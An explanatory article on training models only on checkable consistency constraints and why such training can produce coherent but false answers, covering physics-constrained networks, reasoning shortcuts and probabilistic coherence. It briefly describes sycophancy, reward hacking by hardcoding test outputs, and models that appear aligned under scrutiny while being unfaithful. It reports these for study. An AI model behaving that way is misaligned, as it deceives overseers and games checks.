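# Consistent but false: what a capable AI can learn when it is trained only on checkable constraints

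## What is training on constraints alone, and what is feared of it?

Constraint-only supervision trains a machine-learning model by scoring only whether its outputs fit together as correct outputs must. Nobody supplies the correct outputs. A weather model trained this way would lose points whenever its chances of rain and no rain failed to add up to one, but its score would not depend on whether it rained. Researchers in computer vision have used the method to avoid having to label pictures. Some AI safety researchers hope to use it on systems with more knowledge than the people overseeing them. The worry is that a model can satisfy every constraint with false answers.

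### Scoring without an answer key

Ordinary supervised training uses a set of examples, each pairing an input x with its correct output y, the label. The inputs might be photographs and the labels the names of the animals in them. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far its output is from the label. Training gradually adjusts these numbers to reduce the total loss over all the examples. All the information about which outputs are right comes from the labels.

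Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, took y away. In place of the loss they put a penalty g(x, f(x)), which looks at the input and the model's own output and grows as the output departs from some known relation. Training then searches for the function that minimises

Σ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f)

where R(f) is a regularisation term, a built-in preference for some functions over others, usually for simpler ones. In their first experiment the relation was the parabola that any thrown object follows, and a network learned from it to track a pillow through the air.

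A relation of this kind is a constraint: something that the true answers to several questions must satisfy, and that a supervisor can check without knowing those answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Let P be a relation among inputs and Q a relation among outputs, both simple enough for a person to verify. A consistency rule states that whenever some inputs satisfy P, the true answers to them satisfy Q. The model obeys the rule if, for all inputs,

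P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

One of their examples uses two forecasts, that Argentina would win the 2026 World Cup and that it would survive the group stage. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whatever the results turn out to be.

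If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. The violation does not show which. Fluri and colleagues found violations that even a beginner could recognize as errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Although rotating or mirroring certain boards makes no difference to the game, it changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%.

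A pass does not support a comparable conclusion. A forecast of 20% for the title and 70% for the group stage satisfies the rule, and so does one of 2% and 5%. A pass is some evidence that the answers are right if wrong answers would probably have failed. It becomes weaker evidence once the model is trained to satisfy the constraint, because training then rewards any way of passing. Fluri and colleagues proposed their rules as tests of finished models, whereas constraint-only supervision uses such rules as the training objective.

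### The case for consistency

Labels come from people, or from checks that people build. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) state in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that good human supervision is hard or impossible to get for models with superhuman capabilities. Models can copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit the flaws in human ratings. But a person who cannot judge a ten-year forecast can often see that two forecasts contradict each other. Wen and colleagues fine-tune a model on its own labels. They search for a set of labels that avoids contradictions and in which the model can easily predict each label from the rest.

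In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent argument for training on consistency. They base it on the faults of present models, not superhuman ones. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to shift its answers toward the user's stated opinion. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so the fault appears only when someone compares the replies to two users who asked the same thing. They see the same pattern in models that learn a fact without its consequences, and in models that give confident wrong answers. Conventional training scores each response separately, so they propose adding a function φ that scores several inputs and outputs together, for instance 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not.

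Pres and colleagues argue that this training is practical because the relation is usually easier to write down than the right behaviour. It is also easier for a model to judge whether two responses agree than to produce the agreeing response, so models can do much of the checking. The training need not teach anything new, since it only narrows down behaviours that the model can already produce. They also suggest that the effect may spread beyond the relations used in training, much as training on some instructions made models better at following instructions in general.

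Pres and colleagues do not recommend constraint-only supervision, because some useless behaviours satisfy φ perfectly, such as giving answers so cautious that they never contradict one another. They would combine consistency with ordinary training on data or human feedback, or keep the model close to its pretrained state. They also discuss a model that is coherent but unfaithful and optimises for appearing aligned under scrutiny. They expect such deception to become harder to sustain as the constraints cover more inputs and more kinds of question, but they have not shown this. The experimental evidence so far is mixed. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to have some fault. Sycophancy, the leading example in the case for consistency, got worse more often than it improved.

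### The argument against relying on it

A coherent fabrication is a set of outputs that satisfies all the constraints and is false. The argument that training on constraints alone can produce one has five steps.

1. Constraints are necessary conditions for truth, and not sufficient ones. (Logic: the definition says that true answers satisfy them, and does not say that only true answers do.)
2. False answers satisfy them too. (Logic, once the constraints are on the table: some sets leave a single solution, many leave more, and one can work out which.)
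3. The score is the same for the true answers and for any false ones that satisfy every constraint. (Logic: g depends on inputs and outputs and on nothing else, so both get a penalty of zero.)
4. The optimizer settles on whichever solution is easiest to reach. (Empirical.)
5. Greater skill removes the slips that would have exposed a false solution. (Empirical.)

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) illustrates the logical part with a puzzle. A network has to read four symbols that stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The only constraints are that the first and fourth symbols add up to 3, and that the second and third also do. The set of all readings that satisfy the constraints, whether correct or not, is called the solution set. Here it has eight members, one of which is correct. Swapping the digits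 of the second and third symbols turns one member into another without changing either sum. A change like this, which alters the answers but breaks no constraint, is called a symmetry.

More information can shrink the set. An anchor is a question whose correct answer someone knows independently and uses in training or checking. If a supervisor reveals that the second symbol is 1, the third must be 2, and two readings remain, because the first and fourth can still trade places. (The paper gives four, which is the count if different symbols may share a digit.)

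Since the score cannot break the tie among solutions, the regularisation term, the design of the network or the point where training starts has to. Stewart and Ermon hoped that false solutions would either not exist or be "too strange to converge to in practice". This was largely true for the thrown pillow. But when they tried to track a walking man using only the rule that he moves at constant speed, the network always converged on the same position for every frame until they added further terms to prevent it.

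When several labellings satisfy the constraints equally well, which one a pretrained language model learns depends mostly on its prior, meaning what it already favours before this training. The optimists' strongest argument is that pretraining on human text has given the model rich representations of concepts such as truth and mathematical correctness, so the true labelling may well be the easiest coherent one to find. Wen and colleagues matched the accuracy of training on correct labels in two tests, one of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics.

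Whether a model learns the truth depends on salience, which is how readily its internal representations separate examples by a given feature. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference that pretraining would not make salient, and their method did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests label-free methods on data in which another feature competes with the wanted one, for example a statement's political leaning with its factual accuracy. Most methods picked up the more salient feature, even when the prompt specified the other. The fourth step is therefore true as a general description, but how often the easiest solution is also the true one remains an open question.

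Tests of models not trained on constraints support the claim about skill. Fluri and colleagues tested whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite sum to one. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated this rule in 52.6% of cases, and GPT-4, the more capable model, did so in 10.9%. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked nine models of different sizes the same questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but errors that were identical in all fifteen repeat samples stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

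Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave fewer wrong answers, but those wrong answers were more alike. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. A stronger model is therefore right more often, but a check that looks for disagreement catches a smaller share of its remaining errors.

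These studies concern repeated answers to one question. A shared error, one that recurs in the same direction across many questions, is even harder to catch. Suppose a forecasting model overestimates the pace of battery research. Its forecasts of car sales, oil demand and the price of grid storage will then all be wrong in ways that follow from that overestimate, and averaging over the questions will not cancel the error. A capable model would apply the mistaken assumption consistently, whereas a weaker one might drop it partway through and contradict itself.

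### Hallucination, faulty checks and lies

Ordinary hallucinations tend to vary from one answer to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for the first author's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. They explain that models guess when uncertain because most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Repeating the question can expose such guesses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. They note that it does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad, and a coherent fabrication is systematic.

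Coherent fabrication also differs from reward hacking, which Africa and Mani describe as using gaps in a specification to score highly without doing what the task intends. For example, a model might write a program that contains the expected test results and computes nothing. A supervisor who notices this can fix the test. In a coherent fabrication, every constraint is valid and every check works as designed, so the supervisor has no faulty test to fix and needs more information to correct the problem.

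To lie, a system must have the true answer available and give a different one for some purpose. The term "coherent fabrication" doesn't imply such intent. Training can arrive at a false solution in the same way as a true one, and the model may have no better answer. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose dishonest models, on the assumption that a model can give consistent answers more easily when it is telling the truth. That assumption doesn't help detect false answers from a model that isn't hiding a true one.

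### Trivial and rich fabrications

Some coherent fabrications are trivial solutions, which satisfy the constraints while ignoring the input. For example, a model may give the same answer to every question. A majority-vote reward, which gives a model credit for the most common answer among its own samples, allows this because a model that always repeats itself always agrees with the majority. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) describe a similar failure. They replaced all labels for the handwritten digit 6 with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule vacuously by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and never learn what a 6 looks like. Looking through the outputs usually reveals such failures, and a term that rewards variety often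 prevents them.

Rich fabrications vary with the input, as real answers would. Takemura and Inoue give an example in which a network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits and given only the sum of each pair. The pairs are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets all four sums right. So does one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Given a 3 and a 4, a pair absent from training, the first network would report 5 instead of 7. A rule that no two different digits may be read as the same number would exclude both false readings here. The puzzle of the four symbols already has that rule, and seven false readings are still possible.

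## How many wrong answers fit physical and logical constraints?

The four-symbol puzzle has few enough readings to list by hand. Physical constraints usually leave infinitely many solutions, and some of the false ones are easy to overlook. Stewart and Ermon's three experiments illustrate this, since each successive constraint needed more help to lead the network to the right answer.

### A thrown pillow

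Stewart and Ermon filmed 65 throws of a pillow with a laptop webcam at ten frames a second. They then trained a small network, starting from random weights, to turn each frame into a single number, which they wanted to be the pillow's height. Over time, the height of a thrown object follows a parabola, and gravity fixes its curvature. For every run of five frames they fitted the closest parabola with that curvature to the network's outputs and penalised the distance from it:

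g(x, f(x)) = Σ |ŷᵢ − f(x)ᵢ|

Here f(x)ᵢ is the output for frame i and ŷᵢ is the fitted parabola's value at that frame. The fit leaves the starting height and starting speed free.

On new frames, the outputs had a 90.1% correlation with hand-marked heights. A network trained on such labels reached 94.5%, but its task was slightly easier because it predicted height in pixels and did not have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera. Stewart and Ermon conclude that the constraint, together with ordinary regularisation, recovers the height up to an additive constant. The constraint cannot determine this constant, because moving a parabola up or down does not change its curvature. The fixed curvature does exclude some other false answers, such as doubling every height, which would double the curvature, or giving the same height for every frame, which would remove it.

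### The tilted ruler

The parabola leaves another freedom, which Stewart and Ermon do not mention. The derivation below is not theirs and needs only school mechanics. Let h be the height of a thrown object, s its horizontal position, and a the acceleration due to gravity. At time t,

h(t) = h₀ + vt − ½at²

s(t) = s₀ + ut

Gravity does not act sideways, so the horizontal position changes linearly. Now multiply it by any number k, and add the result and a constant C to the height:

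h(t) + k·s(t) + C = (h₀ + ks₀ + C) + (v + ku)t − ½at²

The curvature is the same as before. Only the starting height and speed have changed, and the fit leaves both free. So a network that outputs h + ks + C has zero penalty on every throw, whatever k and C are. Its output is the pillow's position along an axis tilted from the vertical, with the scale stretched to match the tilt.

With k = 0.5, the height reading rises by half a metre for every metre the pillow moves to the right, even if its true height doesn't change. A pillow crossing the picture at 4 metres per second seems to reach its highest point about 0.2 seconds late if it flies right, and about 0.2 seconds early if it flies left. Filming more throws would not reveal the mistake, since the same k fits all of them.

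The network could probably have learned such a reading, because a network with the same settings learned to report horizontal position in the second experiment. The physics permits any value of k, so if k stayed near zero, the cause was the regularisation or the course of training. The reported correlation doesn't show how near to zero k was. If the pillow's horizontal and vertical positions vary equally and independently across the test frames, the correlation between the tilted reading and the true height is the cosine of the angle of tilt, and a tilt of 26 degrees would by itself lower it to 90%. Ordinary error probably explains much of the shortfall, since the network trained on labels fell short too, but a moderate tilt would be hard to detect from this correlation.

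### A walking man

In the second experiment the network had to find the horizontal position of a man walking across the picture. The constraint was that he moves at constant speed over short periods, so his positions in successive frames should lie on a straight line. If the positions y satisfy this, so does λy + C for any numbers λ and C. Without gravity there is no fixed curvature to settle the scale, and λ can even be zero. That gives the constant answer on which the network always converged until Stewart and Ermon added two terms:

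g(x) = (distance from a straight line) + 0.6·h₁ + 0.8·h₂

The term h₁ is minus the standard deviation of the outputs, so it rewards outputs that vary. By itself, it would reward ever larger values, so h₂ penalises outputs below 0 or above 10. The network's predicted positions then had a 95.4% correlation with the true ones. The same network trained on labels reached 80.5%, which Stewart and Ermon attribute to overfitting on a data set of only 11 walks.

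The added terms rule out the constant answer but still allow a mirrored one. If f(x) is a solution, then 10 − f(x) has exactly the same loss, because it is just as straight, varies just as much and stays within the same range. A network that learned the mirrored version would track a man walking left as walking right. The 95.4% correlation does not rule this out, because Stewart and Ermon fitted the scale and offset separately for each walk before measuring it, and a negative scale undoes the mirroring. They acknowledge that the scale and offset can differ between scenes and that the score therefore does not demonstrate a complete solution.

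Constant answers had already been a problem in image segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to. Pathak, Krähenbühl and Darrell (2015), in *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, trained a network using lists of the objects in each picture, without pixel labels. Their most natural constraint was that no pixel may carry the label of an object missing from the list. A network can satisfy this by labelling everything as background. They also required each listed object to cover at least about 5% of the picture, and the background to cover between 30% and 70%.

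### Mario and Peach

The third experiment replaced physics with logic. Each picture showed some of four video-game characters, and Mario was always there when Peach was. Two networks had to report whether a picture contained Peach (y₁) and whether it contained Mario (y₂). The constraint was y₁ ⇒ y₂, meaning that if Peach is present, so is Mario. Answering "both present" for every picture satisfies it, and so does never reporting Peach. Stewart and Ermon therefore trained on the sum

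(penalty for breaking y₁ ⇒ y₂) + 0.65·h₁ + 0.65·h₂ + 0.95·h₃

where h₁ penalises answers that change when the picture is mirrored, h₂ rewards answers that vary between pictures, and h₃ favours answers spread over the three allowed states. Learning failed if they left out any one of these terms.

Even together, the constraints do not determine which state each group of pictures shows. The three states are neither character, Mario alone, and both. A network can sort the pictures correctly into three groups and still assign the states to the groups in any order. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so six solutions fit the constraints, and five of them are false. If the three kinds of picture are equally common, all six solutions have the same score on every term.

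| Report when neither is there | Report when Mario is alone | Report when both are there | What the "Peach" output detects | What the "Mario" output detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | Mario alone | both | Peach | Mario |
| Mario alone | neither | both | Peach | both or neither |
| neither | both | Mario alone | Mario without Peach | Mario |
| both | Mario alone | neither | absence of Mario | absence of Peach |
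| Mario alone | both | neither | Mario without Peach | absence of Peach |
| both | neither | Mario alone | absence of Mario | both or neither |

The first row is the true solution, and the second is Stewart and Ermon's example of a false one. In the fourth row, the two outputs obey the rule "if Mario is absent, so is Peach", which is logically equivalent to the original. The table covers only answers that depend on Mario and Peach. The other two characters, Yoshi and Bowser, appear at random, and a network would also always satisfy the implication if it output Peach when both Yoshi and Bowser were present and Mario when Yoshi was present.

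Stewart and Ermon changed the design of the networks to get the true solution. Each network had to base its answer on one small region of the picture, and if the first network reported Peach, the second could not use the same region. It is hard to tell from one region whether a picture shows both characters or neither. The trained networks described the 128 test pictures correctly. But the restriction does not logically exclude every false row, because a network could look at Mario wherever he stands and report that he is absent, as the fourth row requires.

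### Symmetries of a constraint set

Most of the freedoms in these experiments are symmetries. A change σ to the answers is a symmetry if σ(f) belongs to the solution set S for every f in S. Raising all heights by the same amount and tilting the ruler are symmetries of the parabola constraint, mirroring the walk is a symmetry of the second experiment's loss, and reordering the three states is a symmetry of the Mario and Peach constraints. The true answers belong to S, so applying a symmetry to them produces other answers with a perfect score. Two symmetries applied in turn also form a symmetry, so a few of them can generate a large family of solutions.

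Pathak and colleagues point out that many outputs satisfy their constraints in theory, but that the network must use the same weights for every picture. In practice, this ties the outputs together and helps the network reach a sensible result. Sharing weights discourages a separate mistake on every picture, but it doesn't protect against a symmetry, which changes every output in the same way and so may need only one alteration to the network.

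A natural way to look for symmetries is to swap two labels and see whether a constraint breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a constraint set has only one one-to-one solution, swapping any two labels in it must break a constraint, but that a set can pass this test and still have other solutions. Suppose three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The correct values are 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit because all three values can shift together around the cycle.

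Some false solutions do not come from a symmetry. In the previous section's example with sums of handwritten digits, one false solution labels both 2 and 4 as 3. Reordering the true labels cannot produce this solution, because 2 and 4 would still have different labels.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The fullest study of such false solutions comes from neuro-symbolic learning, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network takes an input, such as a photograph of a road, and outputs named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian". Fixed rules then derive the final answer from the concepts, for example that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Training normally uses correct labels for the final answer, so it is not constraint-only supervision. But the concepts have no labels, and training checks them only through a relation they must satisfy, as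 with the answers in Stewart and Ermon's experiments.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a network gets every training label right using concepts that do not have their intended meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it exactly, as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that achieves the best possible training score but differs from the true assignment. In the driving example, a network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should, even if the training pictures include every combination of lights and pedestrians.

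The same paper shows how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label, and let α be a map that replaces the true concepts with the ones that the network reports. The number of maps that fit is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

where the sum runs over all the maps that the network could learn, and the term in braces counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One of these maps is the truth, so the number of shortcuts is one less. This counts only networks that commit to a definite reading. A network can also divide its probability between readings that fit, so with the kind of logic layer that sums probabilities, two such readings are enough to give infinitely many mixtures.

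An example from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, is small enough to count in full. The input shows two bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The pairs 00 and 11 have the label 0, and the pairs 01 and 10 have the label 1. A map from true pairs to reported pairs gives correct labels as long as it keeps each pair within its own group:

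- It can send 00 to 00 or 11, and 11 to 00 or 11, which makes four possibilities.
- It can send 01 to 01 or 10, and 10 to 01 or 10, which makes another four.

In total, 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible maps fit, and 15 of those 16 are false. Twelve of the false maps give the same output for different pairs, for instance 00 for both 00 and 11. The other three keep all four pairs distinct. One flips both bits, one swaps them, and one does both.

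In general, if a label follows from M different combinations of concepts, it multiplies the number of maps that fit by M to the power M. With three bits, each label follows from four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit. The network's design can greatly reduce this number. In the two-bit case, if the network has to read each bit separately, only the true map and the map that flips both bits remain.

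Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to count the shortcuts in eight standard benchmarks, and the solver stopped counting at 10,000. Their counts apply to networks that assign one concept to each output. The last column shows the counts when, in addition, no two outputs may share a concept.

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with no shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (two bits) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
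| MNIST-Half (sums of digits up to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The figures for the last four benchmarks come from two to eight made-up examples each, and a full training set would rule out some of these shortcuts. The counts for the four tasks with digits depend only on the rules. Each count took less than a second, but the problem is hard in general. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a constraint set has any shortcut belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

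### How often networks learn shortcuts

Training may not find a false solution even when many exist. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, using training data that contained every combination of concepts. They used three methods: DeepProbLog, which builds the rules into the model, and Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which penalise outputs that break the rules. For each method, they trained networks until 30 had predicted the labels almost perfectly, then examined the concepts those networks had learned.

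| Method | XOR of three bits | Sum of two digits | Both tasks, each concept read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of networks that had learned a shortcut. The XOR result is striking because the input was the three bits themselves, so the network only had to copy them to get the concepts right. Copying looks like the simplest solution, yet none of the 90 networks did it. The correct map was one of 65,536 with the same score, and nothing in the training favoured it in this setting.

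The drop to zero is equally simple to explain if the same network reads each digit separately. The training data include pairs of identical digits. Two 3s sum to 6, and a network that must read both the same way can reach 6 only by reading each as 3. Marconato and colleagues present a general theorem of this kind, by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, in their overview. The argument requires the correct sum as a label, which constraint-only supervision would not supply.

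The number of wrong answers that fit also depends on the training data. In the EvenOdd benchmark, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each made up of two even or two odd digits. The networks read each digit separately, as before. With Semantic Loss, their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Random guessing would get roughly one digit in ten right, so these networks had learned to read nearly every digit as a different one.

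Results on real driving scenes are less clear-cut. In BDD-OIA, the network must identify 21 concepts and choose among four actions. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With them, it scored 68.2 on actions and 60.5 on concepts, so worse concepts went with slightly better driving decisions. The concepts are evidently hard to recognise even with labels, so shortcuts cannot account for the whole gap between 39.4 and a perfect score.

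A model can learn the right concepts and later lose them. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* describes a DeepProbLog model that learned good concepts on a first task and lost them on a second, because a shortcut satisfied the rules of both tasks.

None of these networks had been trained on human text beforehand, so they provide only limited evidence about language models. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to supply some of the missing information about concepts. For example, a model that matches millions of pictures to their captions probably has to distinguish colours from shapes. They also cite evidence that such models still misidentify basic visual concepts, and they leave open whether these models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

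### Which freedoms matter

Units and offsets are usually harmless because they are conventions. Stewart and Ermon's printed formula for the pillow has at² where mechanics has ½at², so a network whose output matched it exactly would double every height in metres. Those heights would correlate just as well with the true ones and would still show which frame has the pillow higher. An offset matters when someone wants to know whether the pillow will clear a two-metre fence, but a single measured height would determine the offset.

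A tilted ruler gives wrong answers even to simple comparisons. With k = 0.5, a pillow that is one metre further to the right and 40 centimetres lower has the higher reading. Nobody can correct this from the readings alone, because the same number can stand for many different heights. Merged concepts have the same defect: if a network reports 3 for both 2 and 4, its report does not contain the difference. Swapped labels preserve all the information, and someone who found out about the swap could rename them. Until then, everything that relies on the names is wrong. (Whether further constraints could remove these freedoms is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

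The harm from a shortcut also depends on how the network is used. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that shortcuts do no damage if the user wants only correct final labels on familiar inputs. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should. But if engineers put the same network into an ambulance and added a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active would not help, because the proof covers whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

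Supervisors who train a model on constraints because they lack the answers are in a similar position to those engineers. They already know the constraints hold, and they want the answers for some other purpose.

The number of false solutions is a poor guide to how harmful they are. The pillow's height has infinitely many possible offsets, but they affect hardly any use of the network. In the EvenOdd benchmark, only one false reading keeps all ten digits distinct, yet a network that learns it can still get correct sums from the wrong digits.

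## Can forecasts be perfectly coherent and badly wrong?

Forecasts can obey every law of probability and still get the worst possible score. In 1937, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published an exact description of the solution set for probabilities. His work also led to a guarantee that favours coherence, but the guaranteed gain is usually small.

### Mixtures of possible worlds

Take a list of events, such as "battery prices halve by 2031" and "electric cars outsell petrol cars in 2031". In any possible world, each event is either true (1) or false (0), so each world corresponds to a row of ones and zeros. Forecasts are coherent if they all follow from one way of spreading probability over the possible worlds. The probability of an event is then the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring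 rules*, give de Finetti's result in this form: a list of forecasts f is coherent exactly when

f = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

where v₁ to vₖ are the rows for the worlds that logic allows, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. In other words, coherent forecasts are weighted averages of the truth tables of possible worlds.

The formula does not depend on which world is actual. A forecaster can put all the weight on a single world, so that f is that world's row. This satisfies every constraint, because the row describes a way things could turn out. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

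Less extreme forecasts can also be coherent and wrong. Let A and B be the two events above, and add a third forecast, that both will happen. There are four possible worlds, and two forecasters might weight them as follows:

| World | A | B | A and B | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Only A happens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
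| Only B happens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both happen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The optimist's forecasts are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the pessimist's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If neither event happens, the optimist scores 0.59 and the pessimist 0.03. If both happen, the optimist scores 0.06 and the pessimist 0.70. Before 2031, no constraint on these three answers can show which forecaster is right.

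We can measure the remaining freedom as a volume. The three forecasts are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The four worlds are four of the cube's corners, and the coherent forecasts fill the tetrahedron with those corners. Three of its edges run from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The determinant of these edges is 1, and a tetrahedron's volume is a sixth of the determinant, so the coherent forecasts fill one sixth of the cube. Three numbers picked at random would therefore be incoherent five times out of six.

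That sounds strict, but it doesn't narrow down A or B at all. If a and b are the forecasts for A and B, the forecast c for both must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

and some c does so for every a and b between 0 and 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, for example, any c from 0.6 to 0.7 will do. A fourth question, whether at least one of the events will happen, has to get the answer a + b − c. Four numbers picked at random almost never satisfy this exactly, so the coherent share of the possible answers falls from a sixth to zero. But a and b can still take any values.

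### What coherence guarantees

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8 and not-A a probability of 0.3. Someone could sell the forecaster two bets, one for $0.80 that pays $1 if A happens and one for $0.30 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that forecasts are coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against them.

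Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8 and not-A a probability of 0.3. These forecasts are incoherent because they add up to more than 1, but if A happens, their Brier score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065. A forecaster who gives 0 for A and 1 for not-A is coherent, and so safe from any Dutch book, but scores 1.0, the worst possible score.

However, Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent forecasts there are coherent ones with a better total score in every possible world. De Finetti began this line of argument using squared error, and the philosopher James Joyce analysed his work in 1998. Predd and colleagues' proof covers all continuous proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they really hold.

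For the Brier score, the better forecasts are simply the nearest coherent ones. Let f be the original forecasts, g the nearest coherent forecasts, and v the row of the actual world. Because the coherent region has no dents, the angle at g between f and v is at least a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem becomes

|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|²

So moving from f to g reduces the squared error by at least |f − g|², whichever world is actual. In the example, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25. The score improves from 0.065 to 0.0625 if A happens, and from 0.565 to 0.5625 if it doesn't. Either way the gain is 0.0025, which is the squared distance divided by the number of questions. No other replacement can guarantee a larger gain. If the forecasts are already coherent, g equals f and nothing is gained.

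The guarantee also covers only the average over all the questions. If A happens, the squared error on A rises from 0.04 to 0.0625, but the improvement on not-A makes up for it. This matters because researchers usually care about the original question and invent the related ones only for checking.

The second half of the theorem is that if a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every world. So for any two different coherent sets, each scores better than the other in some world, as with the optimist and the pessimist.

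Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising language models in training by the size of the best Dutch book against them, which is the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor can guarantee. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, computes this profit from only the model's forecasts and the logical relations between the events. If the profit is zero, no other test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers can find a fault. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other training signals, since the probabilities of a model that passes "could be arbitrary".

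### Are coherent forecasters better?

There is good evidence that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. This is easy to confuse with the claim that making a forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate.

The early tests on language models could not address either claim. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions about events too far in the future to score. GPT-4 strongly violated consistency on 12.5% of reworded questions and 16% of questions about quantities that can only move one way, such as sports records. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, 58.8% of the time, not much better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 68.6%. Randomness between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

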